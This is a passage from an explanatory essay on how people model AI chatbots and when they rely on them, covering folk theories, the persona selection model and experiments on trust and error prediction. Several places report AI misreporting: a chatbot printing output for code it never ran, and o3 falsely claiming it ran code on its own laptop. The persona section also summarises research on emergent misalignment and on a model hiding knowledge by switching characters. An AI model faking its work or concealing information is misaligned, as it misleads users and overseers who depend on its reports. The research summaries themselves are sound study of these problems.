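In 50 conversations, about one in eight of those the researchers could classify, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have a misconception. Twenty involved access to the web, such as when a user gave the chatbot a link to a dataset and asked for a program to process it. Four involved a request to run a program, and four referred to an earlier conversation. One user, for example, asked the chatbot to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents.

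The same requests could be sensible with a different product. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code with GPT-4, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, and later made it a default feature. A user who expected ChatGPT to run code was wrong at first, then right with the correct subscription and setting, and later right by default. Web search has also made it partly true that chatbots are search engines, and some of Adnin and Das's participants were already using products that could search, such as Microsoft Copilot. Memory features have brought the belief that chatbots learn from their users closer to the truth, although the model itself still does not change.

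The word-predictor belief has become less complete for the same reason. It still describes how the model generates text, but it leaves out the search results, saved notes and program output that now help determine what the text says. Advice based on the belief can also go out of date. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites two academic publishers whose policies in April 2026 warned that some models have no information about events after a certain date. That is true of the model's parameters, but a product that searches the web may retrieve news published the same day.

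Users often can't tell from an answer which of these tools the chatbot has used. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which programmers described ChatGPT as searching Google when, according to the logs, search was off. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for the value of "75%" as an exponential. The chatbot wrote a short program and printed its supposed output, 2.117. It had not run the program, but the number is correct for *e*<sup>0.75</sup>. A user who believed the program had run would have seen the correct result they expected.

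A belief can also become true while the conclusion people draw from it remains false. Portia said that when a chatbot gave references, "I don't have to fact check." She may have been right that the product had searched for sources. But the model still generates the descriptions of those sources, and Adnin and Das cite research showing that the references are often inaccurate or don't support the claims attached to them. A user with the older, less accurate belief that the chatbot answers from a database may be no worse off than Portia if they open the links.

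Users need to know which features are switched on in the version of a product they are using, and they can't work this out just from knowing what a language model is. These features can also change without any visible difference in the chat window. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, 2025), an interview study with 20 blind screen-reader users, lists constantly changing capabilities among the difficulties of these tools, alongside errors and bias.

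### What people say and what they do

Interviews can show what people say they believe, but not whether those beliefs guide what they do. People may invent a theory because a researcher asks for one, as Bill did when Kempton asked him about his parents' furnace. They may also lack the words for what they think. Interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words such as "thinking", according to *Where Information Comes From*, a report by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology. A researcher can easily mistake the use of such words for a belief that a chatbot is like a person.

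Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people use with chatbots. The blind users' accounts of when they checked an answer suggest that other things matter at least as much. These users considered what they needed the answer for, how much harm a mistake could do, how hard the answer was to check and whether it seemed odd. They agreed that it was unsafe to rely fully on AI for medical or financial decisions, however they thought it worked. People may therefore check every answer about medicines and none about recipes, whether they believe that a chatbot takes its answers from a database or know that it predicts words.

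Some participants also asked the same question again in a new chat, or asked a different chatbot, and compared the answers. This is a good test that doesn't require a correct understanding of how the chatbot works. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

Conversation logs, by contrast, record what people did but not what they believed. Someone who tells a chatbot to "remove all errors from this program" may think it can run the program, or may have found that blunt requests get better results. When three more members of O'Brien's team labelled a sample of the flagged conversations, their agreement with the earlier labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the minimum of 0.67 that researchers usually want,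 so the counts are better evidence of what kinds of mistake occur than of how common they are.

Hoefer avoided part of this problem by asking people to think aloud while they used the calendar, which recorded their beliefs and behaviour together. But the participant who spoke "like a computer" might have done so out of habit and supplied the reason afterwards. To find out whether a belief causes reliance, researchers would have to change that belief in some randomly chosen users and compare which wrong answers they and the other users accept.

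## Predicting an assistant as if it were a person

Many people get good results from an assistant without any theory of databases or word prediction. They imagine a helpful, well-read person receiving their message and expect roughly the reply that person would give.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and expects the thing to do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what would best serve those goals, given those beliefs.

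Dennett gives the example of playing chess against a computer. A player can often predict the computer's reply by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position, and then looking for its best move. This leaves out how the computer finds the move, but a player who tried to follow the electric currents through its chips would never finish, and even working through the program line by line would take far too long.

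The higher stances take less work because they rest on more assumptions. A user who takes the design stance assumes that the thing has the design they think it has and that nothing is broken. A user who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good enough to produce sensible choices. Both users can therefore rely on their predictions only while the thing works as designed. If a bug makes the chess program mishandle castling, an opponent who expects it to play the best move will be wrong in some positions, and will have to learn something about the program to find out which.

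The physical stance is useless for predicting an assistant. The design stance also helps little, because a user who knows that the system predicts words still doesn't know which tasks it does well. With the intentional stance ("it wants to help me, and it has read a great deal"), the user can form a prediction for almost any message in a second or two.

But it is hard to tell whether an assistant is working as designed. A chess program that makes an illegal move has obviously gone wrong. When an assistant invents a court case, the software is choosing likely text as it always does, and every component may be working properly. The intentional stance has failed without any fault at the lower levels, so nothing prompts the user to try another stance.

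### Shanahan's warning and his alternative

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London warned against applying intuitions about people to these systems. He was concerned with how people use words such as "belief", and wanted to remind them how differently from humans these systems operate. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, but Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*.

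Shanahan's example is a pot of water. A person asked whether it is full can walk over, look inside and report back. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs in situations like this, where people change what they do and say after finding something out. A simple text chatbot cannot look at the pot, but he thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add image input, web retrieval, the ability to run code and perhaps a robot body. He doesn't object to using such words loosely, since telling a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote a certain paper is much easier than describing what its weights predispose it to output.

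Users can therefore ask whether the things that usually accompany a person's knowledge are also present when an assistant makes a claim. Someone who says a shop is open has usually walked past it or looked it up. A chatbot without web search has done neither, but one with web search may have looked it up.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way to keep using everyday words such as "believes" and "wants". They distinguish the characters from the simulator that generates them, which consists of the language model, the software that draws words from it and the user interface. A convincingly played character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but they think it inappropriate to ascribe these to the simulator. A user can therefore predict what the character would say next without assuming that anything in the machine believes it.

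The distinction does not make an assistant harmless. The same paper says it starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects, for instance through e-mail. An assistant that is only playing an indignant customer can still send a real person a rude message.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn the idea of role-play into a theory of what training does. The paper appeared on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they say that others had already proposed its main ideas. On their account, a network has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters would go on speaking in order to predict text well. Further training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They advise anyone who wants to predict an AI assistant to ask what this character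 would do. A shorter account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, adds that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" rather than something developers must work to instil.

In its formal version, the persona selection model treats every training example as evidence about the character. Characters who would have given the answer in the example become more probable, and characters who would have answered differently become less so. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gives a 95 per cent probability to a careful Assistant and 5 per cent to a malicious one. The careful Assistant would put a security flaw into a program, unasked, once in 100 times, and the malicious one 50 times in 100. After one training example with such a flaw, the probabilities become:

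P(malicious | flaw) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

If the user in the example had asked for a flawed program, say for a security class, both characters would have written one about equally often. The flaw would then be no evidence of malice, so the probability would stay near 5 per cent.

When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. This wider change did not occur when they used the same code but had the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. These results make sense if training changes how the network represents the speaker, but someone who thinks of an assistant as an ordinary program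 would not expect them.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers have found patterns of activity that appear when a model processes text by sarcastic or secretive people. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns makes the assistant's own answers sarcastic or secretive. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is, because patterns that a network learned from human text may be the easiest for researchers to find and interpret.

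They acknowledge several limits. The character can vary with the conversation, the network may portray it badly, and sometimes the character disappears. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the reply was a long piece of code. The network had apparently treated the message as part of a program and continued it.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the character accounts for everything that matters. The network may be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or it may have alien aims and use the character only as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. They imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to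 switch from Alice to Bob when the subject comes up. The system as a whole withholds information it has, but neither character lies, so a user who watched for signs of a dishonest personality would find none.

One of Marks and colleagues' own tests counts against the simplest view, that training only changes the odds between characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the version without the further training was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text written in the user's voice, or the network may have acquired preferences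 of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think the test settles which explanation is right.

### What kind of model it is

The belief "it behaves like this character" can be any of the three kinds of model that people call wrong, depending on what the user infers from it.

A user who treats an assistant as a person only to forecast its next reply is using an "as if" model, like the folders on a computer screen, and need not believe anything about how the system works inside. If Marks and colleagues are right, this can also be a simplified model. The assistant character's traits would then correspond to patterns in the network that help cause the behaviour, and the beliefs of a user who had never heard of the network would be incomplete but not false. The belief becomes mechanistically wrong when the user assumes the character has everything else a person has, such as a memory of last Tuesday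 or skills learned in the order children learn them.

The "as if" version is the safest to act on because it needs only a record of good predictions about the kind of behaviour in question, and it gives the user no reason to assume it will predict other kinds well. The simplified version depends on a theory that its proponents think may be incomplete, and much of the evidence for it comes from the company's own models.

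It is unclear how many users believe that assistants have mental states. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number may believe this, and may trust assistants wrongly as a result. But according to *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of earlier research found that people consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Many users may therefore talk about an assistant and predict its behavior as if it were a person, but deny that it is one when asked.

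### Where the person model works and where it fails

For most users, the person model is the easiest way to predict an assistant. They have practised it on other people since childhood, and it covers requests that no manual mentions. It works especially well for tone and for instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a man asks for an e-mail to his boss, gets a draft that begins "Hi Michael!" and asks for something more formal. He can expect "Dear Michael" and a stiffer style throughout without listing the changes. Similarly, the users who spoke to the TellTime calendar as they would to a friend did better than the computer science students who were careful with it.

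Thinking of an assistant as a person can even help a user anticipate faults that a more mechanical picture would miss. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. A user who thought of Gemini as a calculator would have no reason to expect panic and worse decisions to occur together, but one who thought of it as a person would, because people often reason badly when they panic.

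The user model is much less reliable for predicting ability. People usually learn easier tasks before harder ones, so a colleague who can solve differential equations can be trusted to compare two decimals. But language models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself and apologised. Developers tend to fix well-known errors like these, so these examples may soon be out of date, but fixing one error doesn't necessarily prevent others.

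Marks and colleagues explain such mistakes by comparing the network to an author. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C may write a brilliant chemist who says the same, because the chemist's lines can be no more accurate than the novelist's knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of their theory, since the network can still be playing a character when it plays one badly. But it also means that the theory predicts what the Assistant will try to do, not whether it will succeed. Even a user who knows the character perfectly can't tell in advance which easy questions the network will get wrong.

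The same inference can also lead users to underestimate an assistant. A person who could not count the letters in a word probably could not help with a tax return, so a user who sees an assistant miscount letters may stop using it for work it does well.

Confidence causes a similar problem. People who know something tend to say it firmly and in detail, while those who are guessing often hesitate, partly because they would lose others' respect by being confidently wrong. A listener can therefore learn something from the manner of an answer. Developers have trained an assistant's character to sound knowledgeable, but its knowledge depends on what the network learned about the particular subject, so it may describe an obscure drug as confidently as a common one. OpenAI's o3 sometimes falsely claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and even to have copied a number wrongly from the screen,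 an awkward detail that would suggest the story was true if a person told it.

Users respond to these signals. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people took fluent output as evidence of understanding, even when performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. Several experiments have found that people rely less on an assistant when it expresses uncertainty. Researchers have separately measured how far people misjudge what an assistant can do.

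These errors are dangerous because they are systematic. Millions of users will make the same ones, and ordinary conversations don't correct them. But systematic errors are also easier to allow for than random ones. A user can still expect the assistant to be polite and cooperative without treating its manner, or its success at a difficult task, as evidence that its next answer is right. The person model loses little of its usefulness with this change.

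### Does seeing a mind make people rely on it?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen and colleagues report two experiments in which they tried to change people's beliefs about language models. They made three videos, each under five minutes and loosely based on one of Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction. Another presented them as tools and gave advice on using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

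In the first experiment, run in November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how capable language models were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired.

| Type of capacity | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
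| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. Some participants may simply have repeated what the video told them, but the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned. The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, did not noticeably lower the ratings. Seeing more mind in the models did not go with more trust, since participants who watched the tool video reported more trust in the models' output (4.77 out of 7) than those who watched the companion video (4.31).

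Not every message has this effect. The conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports that 529 people attributed much the same mental capacities to language models whether a news story described the models in human terms or as computation. A news story's choice of metaphor may influence people much less than a video that argues for one view.

The second experiment, in August 2025, also measured reliance. Some of the 604 new participants first watched a video. All of them then answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw a response from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct. Separately, half of its explanations contradicted themselves, for example by saying both that divers could visit the city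 and that the government had completely banned diving there.

The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed, but the videos made no clear difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 75.8 per cent with no video. Contradictions in the explanation had a much larger effect, with agreement at 85 per cent when the explanation was consistent and 62 per cent when it was not. The gap was wider among those who had watched the machine video, at 87 and 57 per cent.

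Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of assistants as machines may help people stay vigilant. It may, but in the experiment contradictory explanations came with correct answers as often as with wrong ones, so rejecting them did not make participants more accurate. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better warning sign. Wrong answers that are smooth and consistent give no such warning, and participants mostly accepted them.

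Despite the overall result, beliefs about an assistant's mind may influence reliance. In a further analysis by the same researchers, participants who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, while emotional ratings made no clear difference. The estimated link was small. If it were causal, the half-point rise produced by the companion video would increase agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The videos may therefore have changed reliance slightly, or not at all.

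Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a similar split in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and let them change their own answer. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states. Those who rated it higher on intelligence, which included planning and reasoning, took its advice considerably more often, while those who rated it higher on experience, which included happiness and fear, did so slightly less often.

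The correlation between seeing consciousness in ChatGPT and taking its advice was also slightly negative, at −0.10, and a further analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Yet participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, and those who reported more trust took more advice, with a correlation of 0.41. Since the study did not alter anyone's beliefs, it cannot show that seeing intelligence in an assistant causes people to take its advice. People may instead conclude that an assistant is intelligent because they find its advice useful.

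The advice in this study came from earlier human participants and was right 62.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the new participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their first answer, participants switched in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy did not improve. Relying on the advice was still sensible given what the researchers had told them, because the real ChatGPT would probably have known far more about national populations. The participants may have been roughly right about ChatGPT's intelligence, but they could not tell from that belief whether the particular answers on the screen were better than their own.

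## How well users predict when an assistant will be right

To rely on an assistant safely, a user has to predict which of its answers will be wrong, and knowing its character is little help with that. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term error boundary for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They write it as a function *f* that gives T (right) or F (wrong) for each input *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*):

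*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

The user has a model of this boundary, *m*: *x*′ → {T, F}, where *x*′ is the part of the input that the user can see. Reliance is safe if *m* gives F wherever *f* does. If *m* also gives F in some cases where the system is right, this wastes the user's time but does no other harm.

### Learning an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn such boundaries using a game set on an assembly line. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that found the right answer but earned them nothing, so accepting Marvin's advice paid only if it had more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players could do well only by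 learning when Marvin was wrong.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those, but this early model was too narrow and cost her 16 cents on each small blue circle. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that the colour didn't matter. A player who overrode Marvin on all small objects would also have had a wrong model, but would have lost only the 4 cents available on each small square. Someone who believed that Marvin had poor eyesight and couldn't make out small circles would have been wrong about how it worked, but would have played perfectly.

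Players scored lower when Marvin had two separate kinds of failure instead of one, and generally when the objects had more features. Randomness in Marvin's errors also made the boundary harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the faulty group, and never about the others, players still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85 per cent of the faulty group and 15 per cent of the rest, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action. Even a player who knew this boundary exactly would have earned an average of only (0.85 × 4) − (0.15 × 16) = 1 cent per object by accepting the advice outside the faulty group.

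Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so ordinary users may learn more slowly. Players also found out after every round whether they had been right, which users of an assistant often don't. Even so, the game shows that a system is easier to rely on well when its failures are of few kinds, easy to describe and consistent.

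### From one answer to the next

People can't try an assistant on everything they might ask, so they judge it from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these judgements the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The survey, which did not name any models, produced 18,972 such examples from questions in 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

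For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, learns nothing about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and found that a small language model called BERT could predict fairly well which ones would. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent).

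Many of these inferences would be sensible if the model were a person. In one case, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about income, spending and saving. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic with small whole numbers, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After a few trials, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, but concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. With ten questions of each kind, the first model gets 10 right and none wrong, while the second gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If each right answer is worth $1 and each wrong answer costs $*c*, the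 first model is worth $10 and the second is worth $(20 − 10*c*). The second is therefore worth less whenever a wrong answer costs more than $1.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect, using BERT to estimate what people would expect of each. Their score, from 0 to 1, gives wrong answers more weight the more certain a user wants to be before relying on the model. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest for users who would rely on a model with a 50 per cent chance of being right (0.569) and lowest for users who wanted a 99 per cent chance (0.379).

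But at the 99 per cent level GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the other seven models, which scored between 0.381 and 0.392, and at 90 per cent it was still the best. The score at 99 per cent depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. These scores imply that people would have given every model, weak or strong, a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on the questions it failed. The result is better evidence that people could not foresee any model's failures than that they were worse at foreseeing GPT-4's.

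### Mistakes on easy questions

When people use one answer from an AI system to predict whether it will get another right, they rely heavily on how hard the questions would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux found in laboratory experiments (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) that this predictably distorts people's beliefs. People treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the system's overall ability, so they can reject a useful system because of one silly mistake. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

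How hard people find a question is still a useful guide to whether a model will get it right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. Nearly all the models were right less often as the questions got harder. Users seem to have noticed this. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said ChatGPT's mistakes were often on highly specific or technical topics, and that it did better on simple requests.

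The models were completely reliable at almost no level of difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. The models failed some very easy questions while solving very hard ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions were also less likely than the raw versions to decline to answer, and they gave more plausible but wrong answers.

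Suppose an assistant gets 2 per cent of easy questions wrong and 30 per cent of hard ones. A user asks 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, checks all the hard answers and accepts all the easy ones. The user is right that hard questions are riskier, and checking catches the 30 mistakes on them, but the user still acts on 18 wrong answers to easy questions they thought were safe. Whether those 18 mistakes matter depends on the stakes, because an easy question about a drug dose can matter more than a hard one about chess.

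Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark models' answers as correct or incorrect. Participants accepted few enough wrong answers to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. As the questions got harder, the models made more mistakes, but participants did not reject more answers. They could see which questions were hard but did not take this into account enough when judging the answers.

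### Judging an answer by reading it

A user who cannot predict a mistake from the question might still spot it in the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and the models themselves could do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

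The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well each could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
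| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the explanations and seem to have taken length itself as a sign that an answer was right.

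Participants were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", and both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. But participants still did not choose the correct answer more often, since they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far people overestimate assistants in daily use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent. Participants also could not look anything up on the trivia questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when an assistant gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 67.2 per cent of its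 right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. This result needs the same caution, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers were often the ones participants would have guessed. They do not expect the difference to hold in general, but a wrong answer will still look right to a user who would have made the same mistake.

### Newer models

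The models in these experiments are now old. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama-2 are far weaker than the assistants people used in 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, and such models are now common. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe dozens of similar failures in four later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

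In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for describable patterns in models' errors. They counted a skill as a pattern worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring that skill wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent.

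Nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors were therefore in skills where it was usually right. This is partly a result of the fixed cut-off, since there are fewer skills in which a better model fails a third of the problems. The analysis also left out one skill with zero accuracy, which would have been the easiest failure to describe. But users face the same difficulty, because "Don't use it for this kind of problem" is a good rule only when a model usually fails at something, and a poor one when it fails one time in twenty.

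Stringham and colleagues also asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use an AI system for each of 20 questions. Before any instruction, their choices matched GPT-3.5's successes and failures no more than half the time in 12 of the 15 groups of questions. Participants could also answer that they were uncertain, so half is not the score expected from pure guessing. Still, people with this background should have been better able than most people to predict a language model's mistakes.

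A model's internal activity may predict whether it will be right better than a user's sense of difficulty does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applied simple statistical formulas to this activity, before the model had produced any text, to predict whether it would solve a mathematics or programming problem. The difficulty these formulas measured differed systematically from human judgements and varied from model to model. A user who has learned which problems are hard for one assistant may therefore have to learn this again for another.

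Users can't see this activity, but they can ask an assistant how likely it is to succeed, which is less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted their own success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

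Some people's judgments predict a model's accuracy better than the model's own stated confidence does. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models' stated confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones, but the models were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. This is compatible with the findings of Steyvers and colleagues, who calculated confidence from a model's probabilities instead of asking it for a rating, and whose readers mostly lacked expert knowledge. The *SciPredict* result suggests that a user who knows a subject well can judge which questions in it an assistant is likely to get right.

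None of this newer research repeats the experiments of Vafa, Steyvers or Zhou and their colleagues with the assistants of 2026, so it cannot show whether the gaps between what people expect and what assistants can do have narrowed. As assistants make fewer mistakes, a user who expects every answer to be right will predict correctly more often, without having learned anything about when the assistant fails.

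### When errors become rarer

People may check an assistant less as it improves. If the checks find every error, the number of wrong answers that a user acts on is:

number of answers × error rate × share of answers not checked

An improvement therefore does more harm than good if the share of unchecked answers grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The table shows this for 1,000 equally important answers, again with invented figures.

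| Error rate | Share of answers checked | Wrong answers the user acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 |

The assistant with a 2 per cent error rate makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first, but its user acts on a larger number of mistakes. The last row shows the limit of this effect. Once an assistant makes fewer mistakes than the user used to miss when checking, the user can stop checking and still be safer than before, as long as they use it for the same work.

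The effect also depends on good checks. If each check finds only half the errors, the first user acts on 55 wrong answers and the second on 18, so the better assistant is safer. The danger is therefore greatest for people who can check well but stop doing it. A lawyer who looks up every case an assistant cites will catch the invented ones, and has a lot to lose by stopping. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six nonexistent cases.

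Checking less is often reasonable, because checking takes time and finds less when errors are rare. It becomes dangerous when users cut back on checking important answers as much as trivial ones, or start giving the assistant more important work because it has done well so far.

Rare errors also make the error boundary harder to learn. Suppose a user needs to see five mistakes to recognise a pattern, as the player of Bansal and colleagues' game needed several losses to work out the rule about small circles. If the error rate is 10 per cent and the user checks 90 per cent of answers, this takes about 56 answers on average. If the error rate is 2 per cent and the user checks 20 per cent, it takes 1,250. By then, the supplier may have changed the model or the user may have moved to another job.

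Some evidence suggests that people become careful only after they notice mistakes. Some participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* had expected ChatGPT to be very accurate and grew cautious once they saw errors, which suggests that they would have been less cautious if they had seen fewer errors. The test-track drivers who crashed had also seen almost no mistakes beforehand, but that experiment had no comparison group driving a less reliable car, so it can't show that the car's reliability caused the crashes.

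Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention tend to accept an assistant's output without checking it properly. They used three language models to identify which of 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025 involved people relying on a system without adequate checks. The number of these cases rose as more people used AI, and they remained a substantial share of all incidents. This shows that unchecked reliance is a lasting problem. It does not show that better systems cause it, because the count depends on how many people use AI and which incidents get reported.

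The best evidence on the other side comes from Bansal and colleagues. When Marvin's fault affected a narrower group of objects, such as small circles instead of everything small, Marvin made fewer mistakes and players scored higher, so any added carelessness did not cancel the benefit. Part of the gain came automatically from Marvin's better advice. Players also learned the result of every decision, so careless decisions soon cost them money.

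A direct test would give people assistants with different error rates for the same work and record how often they checked the answers, without telling them after each one whether it was right. None of the experiments described here did this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with these systems.

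## When an assistant changes, misdescribes itself or works unattended

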